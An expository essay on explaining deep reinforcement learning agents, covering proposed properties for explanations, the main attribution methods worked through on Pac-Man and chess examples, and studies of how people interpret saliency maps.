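# User-invariance, implementation-invariance and proportionality: three desired properties of explanations for deep reinforcement learning agents

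## What should an explanation of an agent's action do?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed user-invariance, implementation-invariance and proportionality as requirements for explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which action to take. It stores what it has learned in a neural network, where nobody can simply look up the reason for an action. User-invariance requires the explanation to be the same whoever asks for it. Implementation-invariance requires the method for producing the explanation to work on any network, however it was built or trained. Proportionality requires the explanation to give more weight to things the agent can soon interact with.

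*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) found no shared way of comparing explanation methods across the field. Of the 238 papers it places squarely within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with another method's, and only 55 tested their method on users. Researchers who have neither another method to compare against nor users to test on need some other reason to think an explanation is good, and a list of required properties can provide one.

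### Agents, states and Q-values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical reward, and arrives in a new state. In Pac-Man, the game that Chen and colleagues study most closely, the agent moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. It loses if it meets a ghost, unless it has eaten one of the capsules in the corners of the maze, in which case meeting the ghost brings a high reward.

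Their agent receives the state as six grids of zeros and ones for each of the last two frames, marking the walls, the agent, the ghosts, the scared ghosts, the food and the capsules in a 20-by-11 maze. A *state feature* is any part of the state that can be scored separately, such as one pellet or one ghost. In games where the state is a screen image, the features are pixels or the objects that the pixels form.

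The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a pellet eaten twenty steps from now counts for about 36 per cent of a pellet eaten now.

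The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(a_t, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, r_\tau \;\middle|\; a_t, s_t, \pi\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $r_\tau$ is the reward at step τ, and the sum runs until the game ends. A move towards a pellet can have a low Q-value if it leads into a dead end with a ghost behind.

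An agent can learn these values from play. After each move, it compares its old estimate for that move with a target, which is the reward it has just received plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the new state. It then moves the estimate slightly towards the target. Pac-Man has too many arrangements of pellets and ghosts to store these estimates in a table, so a *deep Q-network* computes them instead. This neural network takes a state as input and returns a Q-value for each action (north, south, east and west), and the agent picks the action with the largest value. After 12,000 training games, the Pac-Man agent won 90 per cent of 100 test games.

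### Two questions about one move

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some state the network returns 41 for west, 40 for north, 33 for east and 20 for south, so Pac-Man goes west. An observer may ask which parts of the state mattered for this action (the feature question). Or they may ask what the agent will do in this state, and why it goes west rather than north (the action question).

An *attribution* answers the feature question with a list of numbers, one for each state feature, that measure how much the feature contributed to an output of the network, in this case the 41. Some methods calculate the numbers from the slope of the output, and others remove a feature and run the network again. A *saliency map* is an attribution drawn over the game screen as a heat map. Saulières counted 32 works that explain agents' actions with saliency maps, more than for any other way of ranking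 features.

People can learn something true from heat maps. Greydanus and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), showed viewers an agent playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. The agent had come to rely on some green "hint" pixels on the screen. After watching the plain video, 67.7 per cent of viewers thought it mainly used the ball. When they also saw the heat maps, 67.7 per cent named the hint pixels.

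The action question is harder to settle this way. Suppose that, in the state above, deleting a distant capsule would lower all four Q-values by 10, while deleting a pellet just to the west would lower only the value for west, by 2. On a heat map for west, the capsule would be five times as bright as the pellet. Yet the capsule doesn't affect the preference for west, since Pac-Man still goes west without it (31 against 30). Without the pellet, Pac-Man goes north (40 against 39). Scoring the features against action probabilities instead of raw Q-values avoids this problem, because an equal shift for all four actions leaves the usual probabilities unchanged. But the viewer still has no rule for turning bright and dim spots into a move. Drawing four maps, one for each action, doesn't help much unless somebody also says how to combine them.

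Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour from the outcomes of that behaviour and from predictions of those outcomes. They criticise earlier work for often leaving unclear which of these it explained. Their example is a car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. The direction determines which way the car turns. The distance helps predict how long the journey will take, but the car would turn the same way without it. A Q-value is a prediction of future reward, so an attribution of a Q-value explains that prediction rather than the agent's action.

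Chen and colleagues argue that people routinely use guesswork to get from an attribution to a conclusion about what the agent is doing. For example, when an attribution map highlights a pellet, a viewer who knows how Pac-Man works concludes that the agent is about to eat it. The attribution doesn't contain that conclusion, and another viewer might reach a different one.

Their evidence comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps. Forty of them went beyond saying where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight the area around a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks,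 and a popular reading is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when they moved it sideways, but it did not.

That result is good evidence that a confident reading of a heat map can be wrong. It is weaker evidence for the argument's other claim, that different people read the same map differently, which Atrey and colleagues observe in the literature but do not measure. A small experiment by Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, comes closer to measuring it. They asked 40 people to predict Pac-Man's next move, half of them from screenshots and half from heat maps that shade whole objects. In one trial, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected a move left, towards a cherry, while 60 per cent of the heat-map group expected a move down, towards some pellets.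 So the maps changed people's predictions, but 40 per cent of those who saw the same maps did not share the majority's prediction. The researchers picked this single trial as an illustration, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the two abilities separately. They had 124 people without AI training follow an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, guess its target each time before seeing any explanation of that decision, and describe its method at the end. Those who saw heat maps gave somewhat better descriptions than those who did not, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). Success at guessing the next move varied considerably between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving over time. Seeing what had mattered in earlier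 decisions apparently did little to help people predict the next one.

Researchers still read maps by eye. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the typical procedure as producing maps for a single agent on a few examples, then inspecting them to interpret the agent's strategy.

### A simple model in the network's place

If people use private rules to turn attributions into actions, one remedy is to write the rule down. Chen and colleagues take this idea from explanation methods that use a simple model to stand in for a complicated one. The best known is LIME, whose application to agents Saulières describes. LIME makes many altered copies of a state, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model approximates the network near that state, and its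 weights serve as the explanation.

Chen and colleagues decline to use LIME itself, for two reasons. It needs more computation than most attributions do. And random alterations can produce states that the game would never contain, such as a maze with a piece of wall missing, so that the stand-in may end up imitating the network's behaviour in situations that never arise. (Some of the attribution methods that they do use share this fault, as they admit of those that average over blends of two inputs: half a pellet is not a state of the game either.)

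Their alternative uses a fixed rule to turn an attribution into a predicted action, which they call an *action reconstruction*. Roughly, the rule assigns each feature the action it most favours, then takes a vote among nearby features. Anyone can check the predicted action against what the agent does, which isn't possible with a heat map alone. The *agreement* is the share of states in which the predicted and actual actions match.

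It is less clear that a correct prediction also explains the move. Chen and colleagues ask in their introduction why the agent chose one action instead of the others, but when they motivate the stand-in, they ask what the agent will do. A rule such as "go to the nearest pellet" might predict most moves of a competent Pac-Man player without containing any information about the network. Agreement shows how well the rule predicts what the agent does, but to learn why, the reader depends on the rule being simple enough to follow and on the attribution underneath it being right.

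### The three properties

The February 2021 version of the paper lists three criteria for the stand-in model. *User-invariance* means that the model's output does not depend on who asks for the explanation. Suppose two players look at the same heat map, in which a pellet to the west and a capsule to the north are equally bright. One concludes that Pac-Man will go west, the other that it will go north. If a player's reading of the map counts as part of the explanation, the explanation violates user-invariance, and Chen and colleagues intend the criterion to exclude such readings.

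*Implementation-invariance* requires that the method for constructing the stand-in not vary with the network's architecture or training routine. Some explanation methods take their scores from an attention layer, a component that certain networks use to weight the parts of their input. Such a method would not work on the Pac-Man network, which has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers but no attention layer. Two networks may still receive quite different explanations, provided that the same method produced both. Elsewhere in the literature on attribution, the term has a stronger meaning, under which two networks with equal outputs on every input must receive identical attributions.

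The full name of the last criterion is "Proportional to Reachability". *Reachability* is the agent's ability to interact with a state feature at the current time, and the stand-in's output should depend more on features that are more reachable. A rule that weighs every pellet in the maze equally violates this criterion, because thirty pellets at the far eastern end would outweigh four right beside the agent to the west, and the rule would predict a move east. Despite its name, the criterion fixes no ratio between reachability and influence on the output. The definition of reachability is also loose. It requires a non-negative number for each feature, and whoever builds the explanation chooses the numbers from what they know about the game. In the Pac-Man experiments the number is the distance in squares, so a larger number means a less reachable feature.

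Chen and colleagues regard the two invariance criteria as clear from their definitions and argue only for proportionality. Some of their attribution maps for Pac-Man gave very high scores to food or ghosts that the agent would need many steps to reach. People who know the game would find that odd, and an explanation meant to convince them should fit what they know.

Chen and colleagues first listed the three properties in February 2021, but the ideas behind them were already in the paper's first version, from September 2020. In that version, they described their chosen attribution methods as implementation-invariant and cited the unreliability of human readings as a reason for a fixed rule. They also favoured local features, under the motto "Local Feature First", but with an emphasis on the agent. Because discounting shrinks distant rewards, they expected the agent to give more weight to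 what was near. The appeal to what users would find convincing appears only in the later version.

Both versions are about the rule that predicts an action. Chen and colleagues give implementation-invariance as a reason for choosing their attribution methods, but they do not present their list as a test for such methods. Requiring attribution methods to have all three properties goes further, but it is reasonable because the stand-in is built from an attribution and much of the work on saliency maps does not involve building a stand-in. However, user-invariance and proportionality change when they are applied to attributions. Once a method's settings are fixed, the numbers in an attribution are the same for everyone, so user-invariance becomes a matter of how people read them. Proportionality changes more. The builder of a stand-in is free to leave distant features out, but an attribution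 that gives a distant capsule a low score is wrong if that capsule affects the network's output.

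## How do the standard attribution methods score the parts of a state?

An attribution lists how much each state feature contributed to an output of the network. The methods differ mainly in which meaning of "contributed" they use.

A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose the output for "west" depends on only two pellets, *a* and *b*, each with the value 1 if it is there and 0 if it is not:

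$$f(a,b) = \min(a+b,\ 1)$$

In a state with two pellets, either one is enough to bring the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. The question is how much of that output to attribute to each pellet. In the formulas below, $s$ is the state, $s_i$ is one of its features, and $f(s)$ is the output being explained.

### Methods that use slopes

*Plain gradient* scores a feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

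$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features, so this method is among those that need the least computation. Iyer and colleagues give the usual reason for trusting it, which is that a linear function approximates the Q-value close to a given state, and the slopes are the weights of that function.

Plain gradient's weakness is that it only considers states close to the actual one. With both pellets present, $a+b$ is 2, well past the point where $f$ stops rising. Shrinking either pellet slightly doesn't change the output, so plain gradient gives both pellets a score of 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic fault. They require that if changing one feature from a reference value to its actual value changes the output, that feature must get a nonzero score.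 Plain gradient fails this requirement whenever the output has levelled off.

Gradient maps are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

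$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(s+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

They recommend a noise level σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of input values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because the correct map was unknown. For the two pellets, noise of 15 per cent almost never takes $a+b$ below 1, so the scores stay practically zero. Chen and colleagues report a *variance* of 0.15 for their Pac-Man grids, which makes σ about 0.39. With that much noise, each pellet would score about 0.03.

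*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by looking at the whole way up. The user first picks a baseline $\bar{s}$, a state that stands for the absence of everything. The method then blends the baseline gradually into the actual state, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies by how much the feature changed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (s_i-\bar{s}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{s}+\alpha(s-\bar{s})\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

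With the baseline (0, 0), both pellet values rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each pellet is 1 until the values reach 1/2 and 0 after that, so each pellet gets a score of 1/2. The scores always add up to the output at the state minus the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If *b* is already present in the baseline, *a* gets 0, because adding a second pellet changes nothing. For Pac-Man, Chen and colleagues used grids filled with zeros, which describe a maze without walls, food, ghosts or even Pac-Man. They concede that this is not a meaningful state. A feature that equals its baseline value also always scores zero. An open corridor is a row of zeros in the grid that marks the walls, so it scores zero even if Pac-Man goes west because the way is clear.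 Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for any method that multiplies slopes by pixel values. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background never appears on the map.

### Methods that remove one part at a time

*Occlusion* needs no slopes. It replaces a feature with a baseline value, runs the network again and records the drop:

$$g_i = f(s)-f(s_{-i})$$

Here $s_{-i}$ is the state without feature $i$. Removing either pellet alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. Chen and colleagues' version can also remove a group of $N$ features together and divide the drop in output equally among them. Removing both pellets as a group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1/2. The scores therefore depend on how the user groups the features, even within one method.

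On a screen image, it is not obvious what "removing" something means. The simplest choice is to cover it with a grey square, but the square has a colour and edges of its own, and the network may react to those. For that reason, the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* blurs a small region instead:

$$I' = I\odot(1-M)+A(I)\odot M$$

$I$ is the current frame, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a soft round mask, close to 1 at the centre of the region and fading to 0 around it. If the region contains the ball in Pong, the blur smears it out and makes its position uncertain. Earlier frames stay sharp. The score of the region is

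$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ lists the *logits*, the raw numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose the logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. They blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80-by-80 image means 256 runs, and drew a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of how good the state is.

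This score squares the change in each action's logit and adds up the results, so it does not show which actions a region affects or whether the region counts for or against them. It can also be large when the agent's behaviour has not changed. If a blur lowered all four logits by 10, every probability would stay the same, but the score would be 200. A blur that lowered only the logit for west by 2, perhaps enough to change the move, would give a score of only 2.

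Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program slides a small template picture of, say, a ghost across the screen to find where it matches, paints over the ghost in the background colour, and takes the difference in the Q-value of the chosen action:

$$w = Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. This is occlusion with better-chosen pieces, and the sign has a plain meaning. A positive $w$ marks an object that raises the expected reward, and a negative one marks an object that Pac-Man would be better off without. The price is that somebody has to supply the templates. And since the method uses raw Q-values, objects like the distant capsule, which matter equally to every action, still get high scores.

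### SARFA

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to keep such objects off the map. They illustrate the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. Object saliency marks White's own queen, which plays no part in the trap, because removing it leaves White worse off whatever the move and so lowers the Q-value of the bishop move. A score that compares the whole policy before and after a change, as the blur method does, marks a black pawn on c6 that is also irrelevant to the move. Removing the pawn makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive, but doesn't change the value of the move to b6.

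SARFA starts by turning the Q-values into probabilities and measuring how much the chosen action $\hat{a}$ loses when feature $i$ goes:

$$P(s,\hat{a})=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a})-P(s_{-i},\hat{a})$$

This solves the problem with the queen, because an equal change in all Q-values doesn't change the probabilities, but the problem with the pawn remains. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the move to b4 becomes more probable, the move to b6 becomes less probable, even though its own value hasn't changed.

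The second part therefore leaves out the chosen action and looks at how the others stand relative to each other:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat{a}}e^{Q(s,a')}}\quad (a\neq\hat{a}),\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P_{\text{rem}}(s_{-i},\cdot)$ from $P_{\text{rem}}(s,\cdot)$. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, so $K$ is 1 when removing the feature leaves the balance among the other actions untouched, and close to 0 when it upsets that balance. $K$ would be useless alone, since a feature with no effect on anything also has $K=1$. The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

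$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Later papers do not always print this correctly. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives $K$ as the divergence itself, which would favour the features that SARFA is meant to suppress.

In the earlier example (41 for west, 40 for north, 33 for east and 20 for south), deleting the distant capsule changes all four values equally, so Δp is 0 and the capsule scores 0. Deleting the nearby pellet lowers only the value of west, by 2, which cuts the probability of west from 0.73 to 0.27. $K$ is 1 and the pellet scores 0.63, so the method correctly scores the pellet above the capsule.

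But suppose there is also a ghost to the east, and going east would be worth 45 without it. Removing the ghost would make Pac-Man go east and cut the probability of west to 0.02, a bigger drop than removing the pellet causes. It would also change the order of the other three actions, which lowers $K$ to 0.13 and the ghost's score to 0.21. The ghost therefore gets a third of the pellet's score, even though it explains why Pac-Man went west rather than east. SARFA gives less weight to features that count against the alternatives than to those that support the chosen action in its own right.

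Puri and colleagues tested the formula on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. The harmonic mean of the formula's two parts matched the players' choices better than either part alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players, who solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps, 57 per cent with no map and 41 per cent with maps from the blur method's formula. Both tests show that SARFA finds pieces that matter to people who understand chess, but not whether those pieces also drive the program's choice. Huber and colleagues make this point about the first test.

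### Methods that remove parts in combination

Occlusion gave both pellets a score of zero because when one is removed, the other can take its place. LIME and Shapley values avoid this by also removing features together.

LIME, the stand-in model that Chen and colleagues decided against, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The user first divides the state into parts. For images, these are usually *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. To make each altered copy $z$, LIME greys out random parts, and it notes in a list $z'$ of ones and zeros which parts remain. The linear model that it fits is the function $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$ that minimises

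$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(s,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The weights $\phi_i$ are the parts' scores, and the user can also cap how many of them are non-zero to keep the explanation short.

With two pellets there are four possible copies, with outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each pellet a weight of 1/2. If a copy without one pellet counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy without both counts a sixteenth as much, each pellet's weight drops to 1/5. As σ shrinks further, the weights approach 0, the score that occlusion gives both pellets. The choice of σ can therefore put each weight anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and nothing about the network or the game determines which σ is right.

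Chance also affects the scores when there are too many copies to try them all. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this because it gives distant copies little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitted explanations.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(C)$ be the output when only the features in the set $C$ are known, and let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features. The score of feature $i$ is

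$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in output when feature $i$ appears, averaged over all possible orders. The first pellet to appear raises the output by 1, and the second doesn't change it. Each pellet comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of 1/2.

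Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total change, features that always make the same difference get equal scores, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression also produces Shapley values if one replaces its distance weighting with a particular formula. That formula gives infinite weight to the full state and the empty one, which forces the line through both points. For the pellets, the two weights must then add up to exactly 1. Lundberg and Lee called Shapley values in this setting SHAP, a name that is now common.

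Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores for the pellets, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is always the smaller number along the straight path from baseline to input, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

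The formula also does not specify what the network should receive in place of an unknown feature. Beechey and colleagues describe two common answers. The *marginal* approach draws the unknown features from typical states without regard to the known ones, so it can create impossible states, such as scared ghosts in a maze where Pac-Man has not yet eaten a capsule. The *conditional* approach avoids this by drawing only from states that agree with the known features, but it can give credit to a feature the network does not use because that feature carries information about one it does use.

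Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most agents, because the number of subsets doubles with each added entry. The Pac-Man agent's grids have 2,640 entries in all. Sampling a few random orders of the entries gives an estimate, but a single order takes 2,640 runs of the network, whereas Chen and colleagues used 50 steps for integrated gradients.

### Methods that work inside the network

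Several methods pass a score back from the output, layer by layer. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the input. *DeepLIFT* runs the network on the actual state and a reference state, and passes back the differences between the two. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero.

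Suppose a network computes the pellet function as $1-\max(0,\,1-a-b)$. Between the empty state and the full one, $1-a-b$ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while the maximum falls by only 1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/2, so each pellet gets 1/2, whereas plain gradient uses the slope at the end point, which is 0. DeepLIFT's ratios do not obey the chain rule, so its scores can depend on the network's wiring.

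The function $\max(0,x)$, known as a ReLU, is the most common building block of these networks. *Guided backpropagation* follows the ordinary gradient but discards negative values whenever it passes back through a ReLU, so only support for the output remains. It passes nothing back through a ReLU that outputs 0, like the one in the example, so both scores are 0.

*Grad-CAM* works on a convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids that each mark where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average slope of the network's output with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the result to the size of the screen, so the map shows no finer detail than the grids do.

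An *attention map* requires no extra calculation, since the attention layer already computes its weights whenever the agent chooses an action. But a weight shows only how much of a region the layer passes on, and later layers may make little use of that region.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the network | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slopes | Whether to keep the sign |
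| SmoothGrad | Slopes | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes | Baseline, number of steps |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | Replacement value, size of the pieces |
| Blur-based saliency | Inputs and logits | Strength of the blur, size of the mask, spacing |
| Object saliency | Inputs and Q-values | Templates, background colour |
| SARFA | Inputs and the Q-values of all actions | How to remove a feature |
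| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Parts, replacement value, σ, number of copies, cap on the number of parts |
| Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | How to fill in unknown features, number of sampled orders |
| LRP | Weights and activations | Rule for dividing the score |
| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations | Reference state |
| Guided backpropagation | Slopes, with changes to the backward pass | Whether to multiply by the input |
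| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its slopes | Which layer |
| Attention map | An attention layer | Which layer |

For most of these methods, the user must also decide which output to explain. Chen and colleagues use action probabilities in their main experiments.

Huber and colleagues write that researchers often adjust the settings of perturbation methods by hand until the maps look reasonable, which does not guarantee that the maps match what the agent relies on. In their study, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them with a numerical test.

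### Which "what if"?

Each method's result for the two pellets is correct, but for a different change to the state. Plain gradient gives zeros because the output would not change if one pellet faded slightly. Occlusion also gives zeros, because the output would not change if one pellet vanished and the other stayed. Integrated gradients measures the effect of both pellets fading in together, and Shapley values are based on the pellets appearing one after the other in random order.

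Readers can misinterpret an attribution map if they don't know which change it describes. Suppose the output falls from 1 to 0 only when both of two pellets are removed. An occlusion map shows both pellets as dark, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the agent ignores them. A Shapley map shows both at half brightness, which may wrongly suggest that removing one would lower the output. This situation is probably common in Pac-Man, because the maze is full of rows of pellets where one can often replace another.

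### Use in recent work on agents

Methods that only remove parts of the state and rerun the network have become popular for agents because, as Huber and colleagues note, they work on any agent without adjustment. Saulières writes that saliency maps in general suit only agents whose state is an image.

Shapley values do not have that limit. Beechey and colleagues list eleven earlier papers that applied them to agents, and propose a version designed for agents. To explain an action, they define $v(C)$ as the average probability of that action over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. They reject the simpler method of giving the agent a placeholder for "unknown", because an agent that never saw the placeholder in training won't necessarily treat it as missing information.

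Their road-sign example shows how much the scores depend on this step. If a car follows the direction and would turn at random without it, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. A second car turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. As in the two-pellet case, either one is enough, so they share the credit and each gets 0.25.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this line of work with approximate calculations. It too scores behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately.

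## Should an explanation be the same whoever asks for it?

Chen and colleagues introduced user-invariance to keep private readings of heat maps out of the explanation. But reading the map is not the only point at which a person can affect the result. Somebody also had to choose a baseline, a blur or a region size before the program could draw anything. For a network $f$ in a state $s$, the whole process looks like this:

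$$\text{conclusion of user } u \;=\; R_u\big(A_{\theta_u}(f,s)\big)$$

$A$ is the attribution method, $\theta_u$ is the settings that user $u$ chooses, and $R_u$ is how that user interprets the result. The network and the state are the same for everyone, so people using the same method can reach different conclusions only if they choose different settings or interpret the result differently.

### Output, settings and reading

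The numbers in a fixed heat map are the same for every user, so they trivially satisfy user-invariance. SmoothGrad, LIME and sampled Shapley values use random numbers, so two people who run them may get slightly different maps. Saving and reusing the random seed removes this difference.

The settings are less innocent. In their definitions of the attribution methods, Chen and colleagues themselves call the occlusion baseline "user-defined", and they leave SmoothGrad's noise level to the user too. This user is the analyst who runs the method, who may not be the person who wants the explanation. In the two-pellet example, an analyst who removes the pellets singly and one who removes them as a pair would draw quite different maps of the same network in the same state. A laboratory can prevent this by fixing the settings before anyone asks for an explanation, though a badly chosen baseline then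 gives everybody the same misleading map. (Action reconstruction has settings of its own, such as how far away a feature may be and still get a vote.)

Action reconstruction replaces each user's private way of interpreting the attribution, $R_u$, with a single published rule $R$. However, $R$ only gives the predicted action. A player who is told "west" and still wonders why has to interpret the attribution using $R_u$ again.

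### What researchers have read into saliency maps

Most of the evidence that private readings cause problems comes from the survey by Atrey and colleagues. They picked 11 papers out of 90 and found 46 claims in them, only three of which came with further experiments. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps or the nine based on attention maps came with any.

Some of the claims seem hard to test. In the racing game Enduro, the highlighting moved from the other cars to the counter that shows how many are left to pass, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent shot at a diver it had supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that no misunderstanding took place.

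Two other claims on their list, both about Breakout, come from a single paper. One of its agents had a bright spot at the end of a finished tunnel, and the researchers concluded that it regarded shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. Another had a bright area near the top of the screen, and they speculated that it had no concept of a tunnel and simply aimed where it had hit before. A different reader could easily have swapped the two interpretations.

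Saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it was memorising positions. To test this, the researchers put an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. Anyone can repeat this test, however they interpret the maps, and the claims made without experiments lacked such a test.

The survey is limited as evidence. A claim made without an experiment may still be true, and 17 of the 46 claims, including the one about celebrating, come from a single paper.

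### The tunnel test

Before testing the popular idea that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues wrote it out as a chain of inferences: the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, so it will move its paddle to send the ball there.

They checked this in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Unlike painting on the screen, this produces pictures that the game itself could produce. The tunnel became dimmer when they shifted the wall of bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted it to the right. The paddle was on the right, so the brightness may have depended on how close the tunnel was to the paddle. To test this, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear, and it did not reappear in a mirror image of the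 scene either. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location.

The test refutes the general claim that the agent recognises a tunnel as such. An agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels only in the part of the wall where it usually digs them.

The Breakout study is also awkward evidence for user-invariance, because the popular tunnel reading would still have been wrong if every viewer had shared it. The study most directly supports testing a reading before relying on it. User-invariance helps with this, because a written rule can be tested, while an intuition has to be written down first. But readers don't have to agree for their readings to be tested. Atrey and colleagues ask each reader to put a claim into a standard form (these things are bright, so the agent has learned this, so it will do that) and then change the game to see whether it holds. Readers can start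 with different hypotheses and use the experiment to decide between them.

### Why people might need different explanations

The opposite view is that the correct explanation depends on who asks. According to *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), a why-question usually compares what happened, called the *fact*, with what the asker had in mind instead, called the *foil*. Two people who watch the same move may have different foils, and then the correct answers differ too.

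The earlier example of Pac-Man's move west, with a pellet just to the west and a ghost to the east, shows how. Removing each of them in turn gives these Q-values:

| Removed | West | North | East | West minus north | West minus east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 40 | 33 | 1 | 8 |
| The pellet | 39 | 40 | 33 | −1 | 6 |
| The ghost | 41 | 40 | 45 | 1 | −4 |

Someone who expected Pac-Man to go north rather than west needs to hear about the pellet, because without it north would have been better. The ghost doesn't affect that comparison, but someone who expected a move east needs to hear about it. Telling this person about the pellet would be accurate but nearly useless, since west beats east with or without it. A single explanation for both people would have to leave one of them unsatisfied or include every comparison. With four actions there are three comparisons per move, which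 is manageable, but people also ask about whole routes, and there are far too many of those to list.

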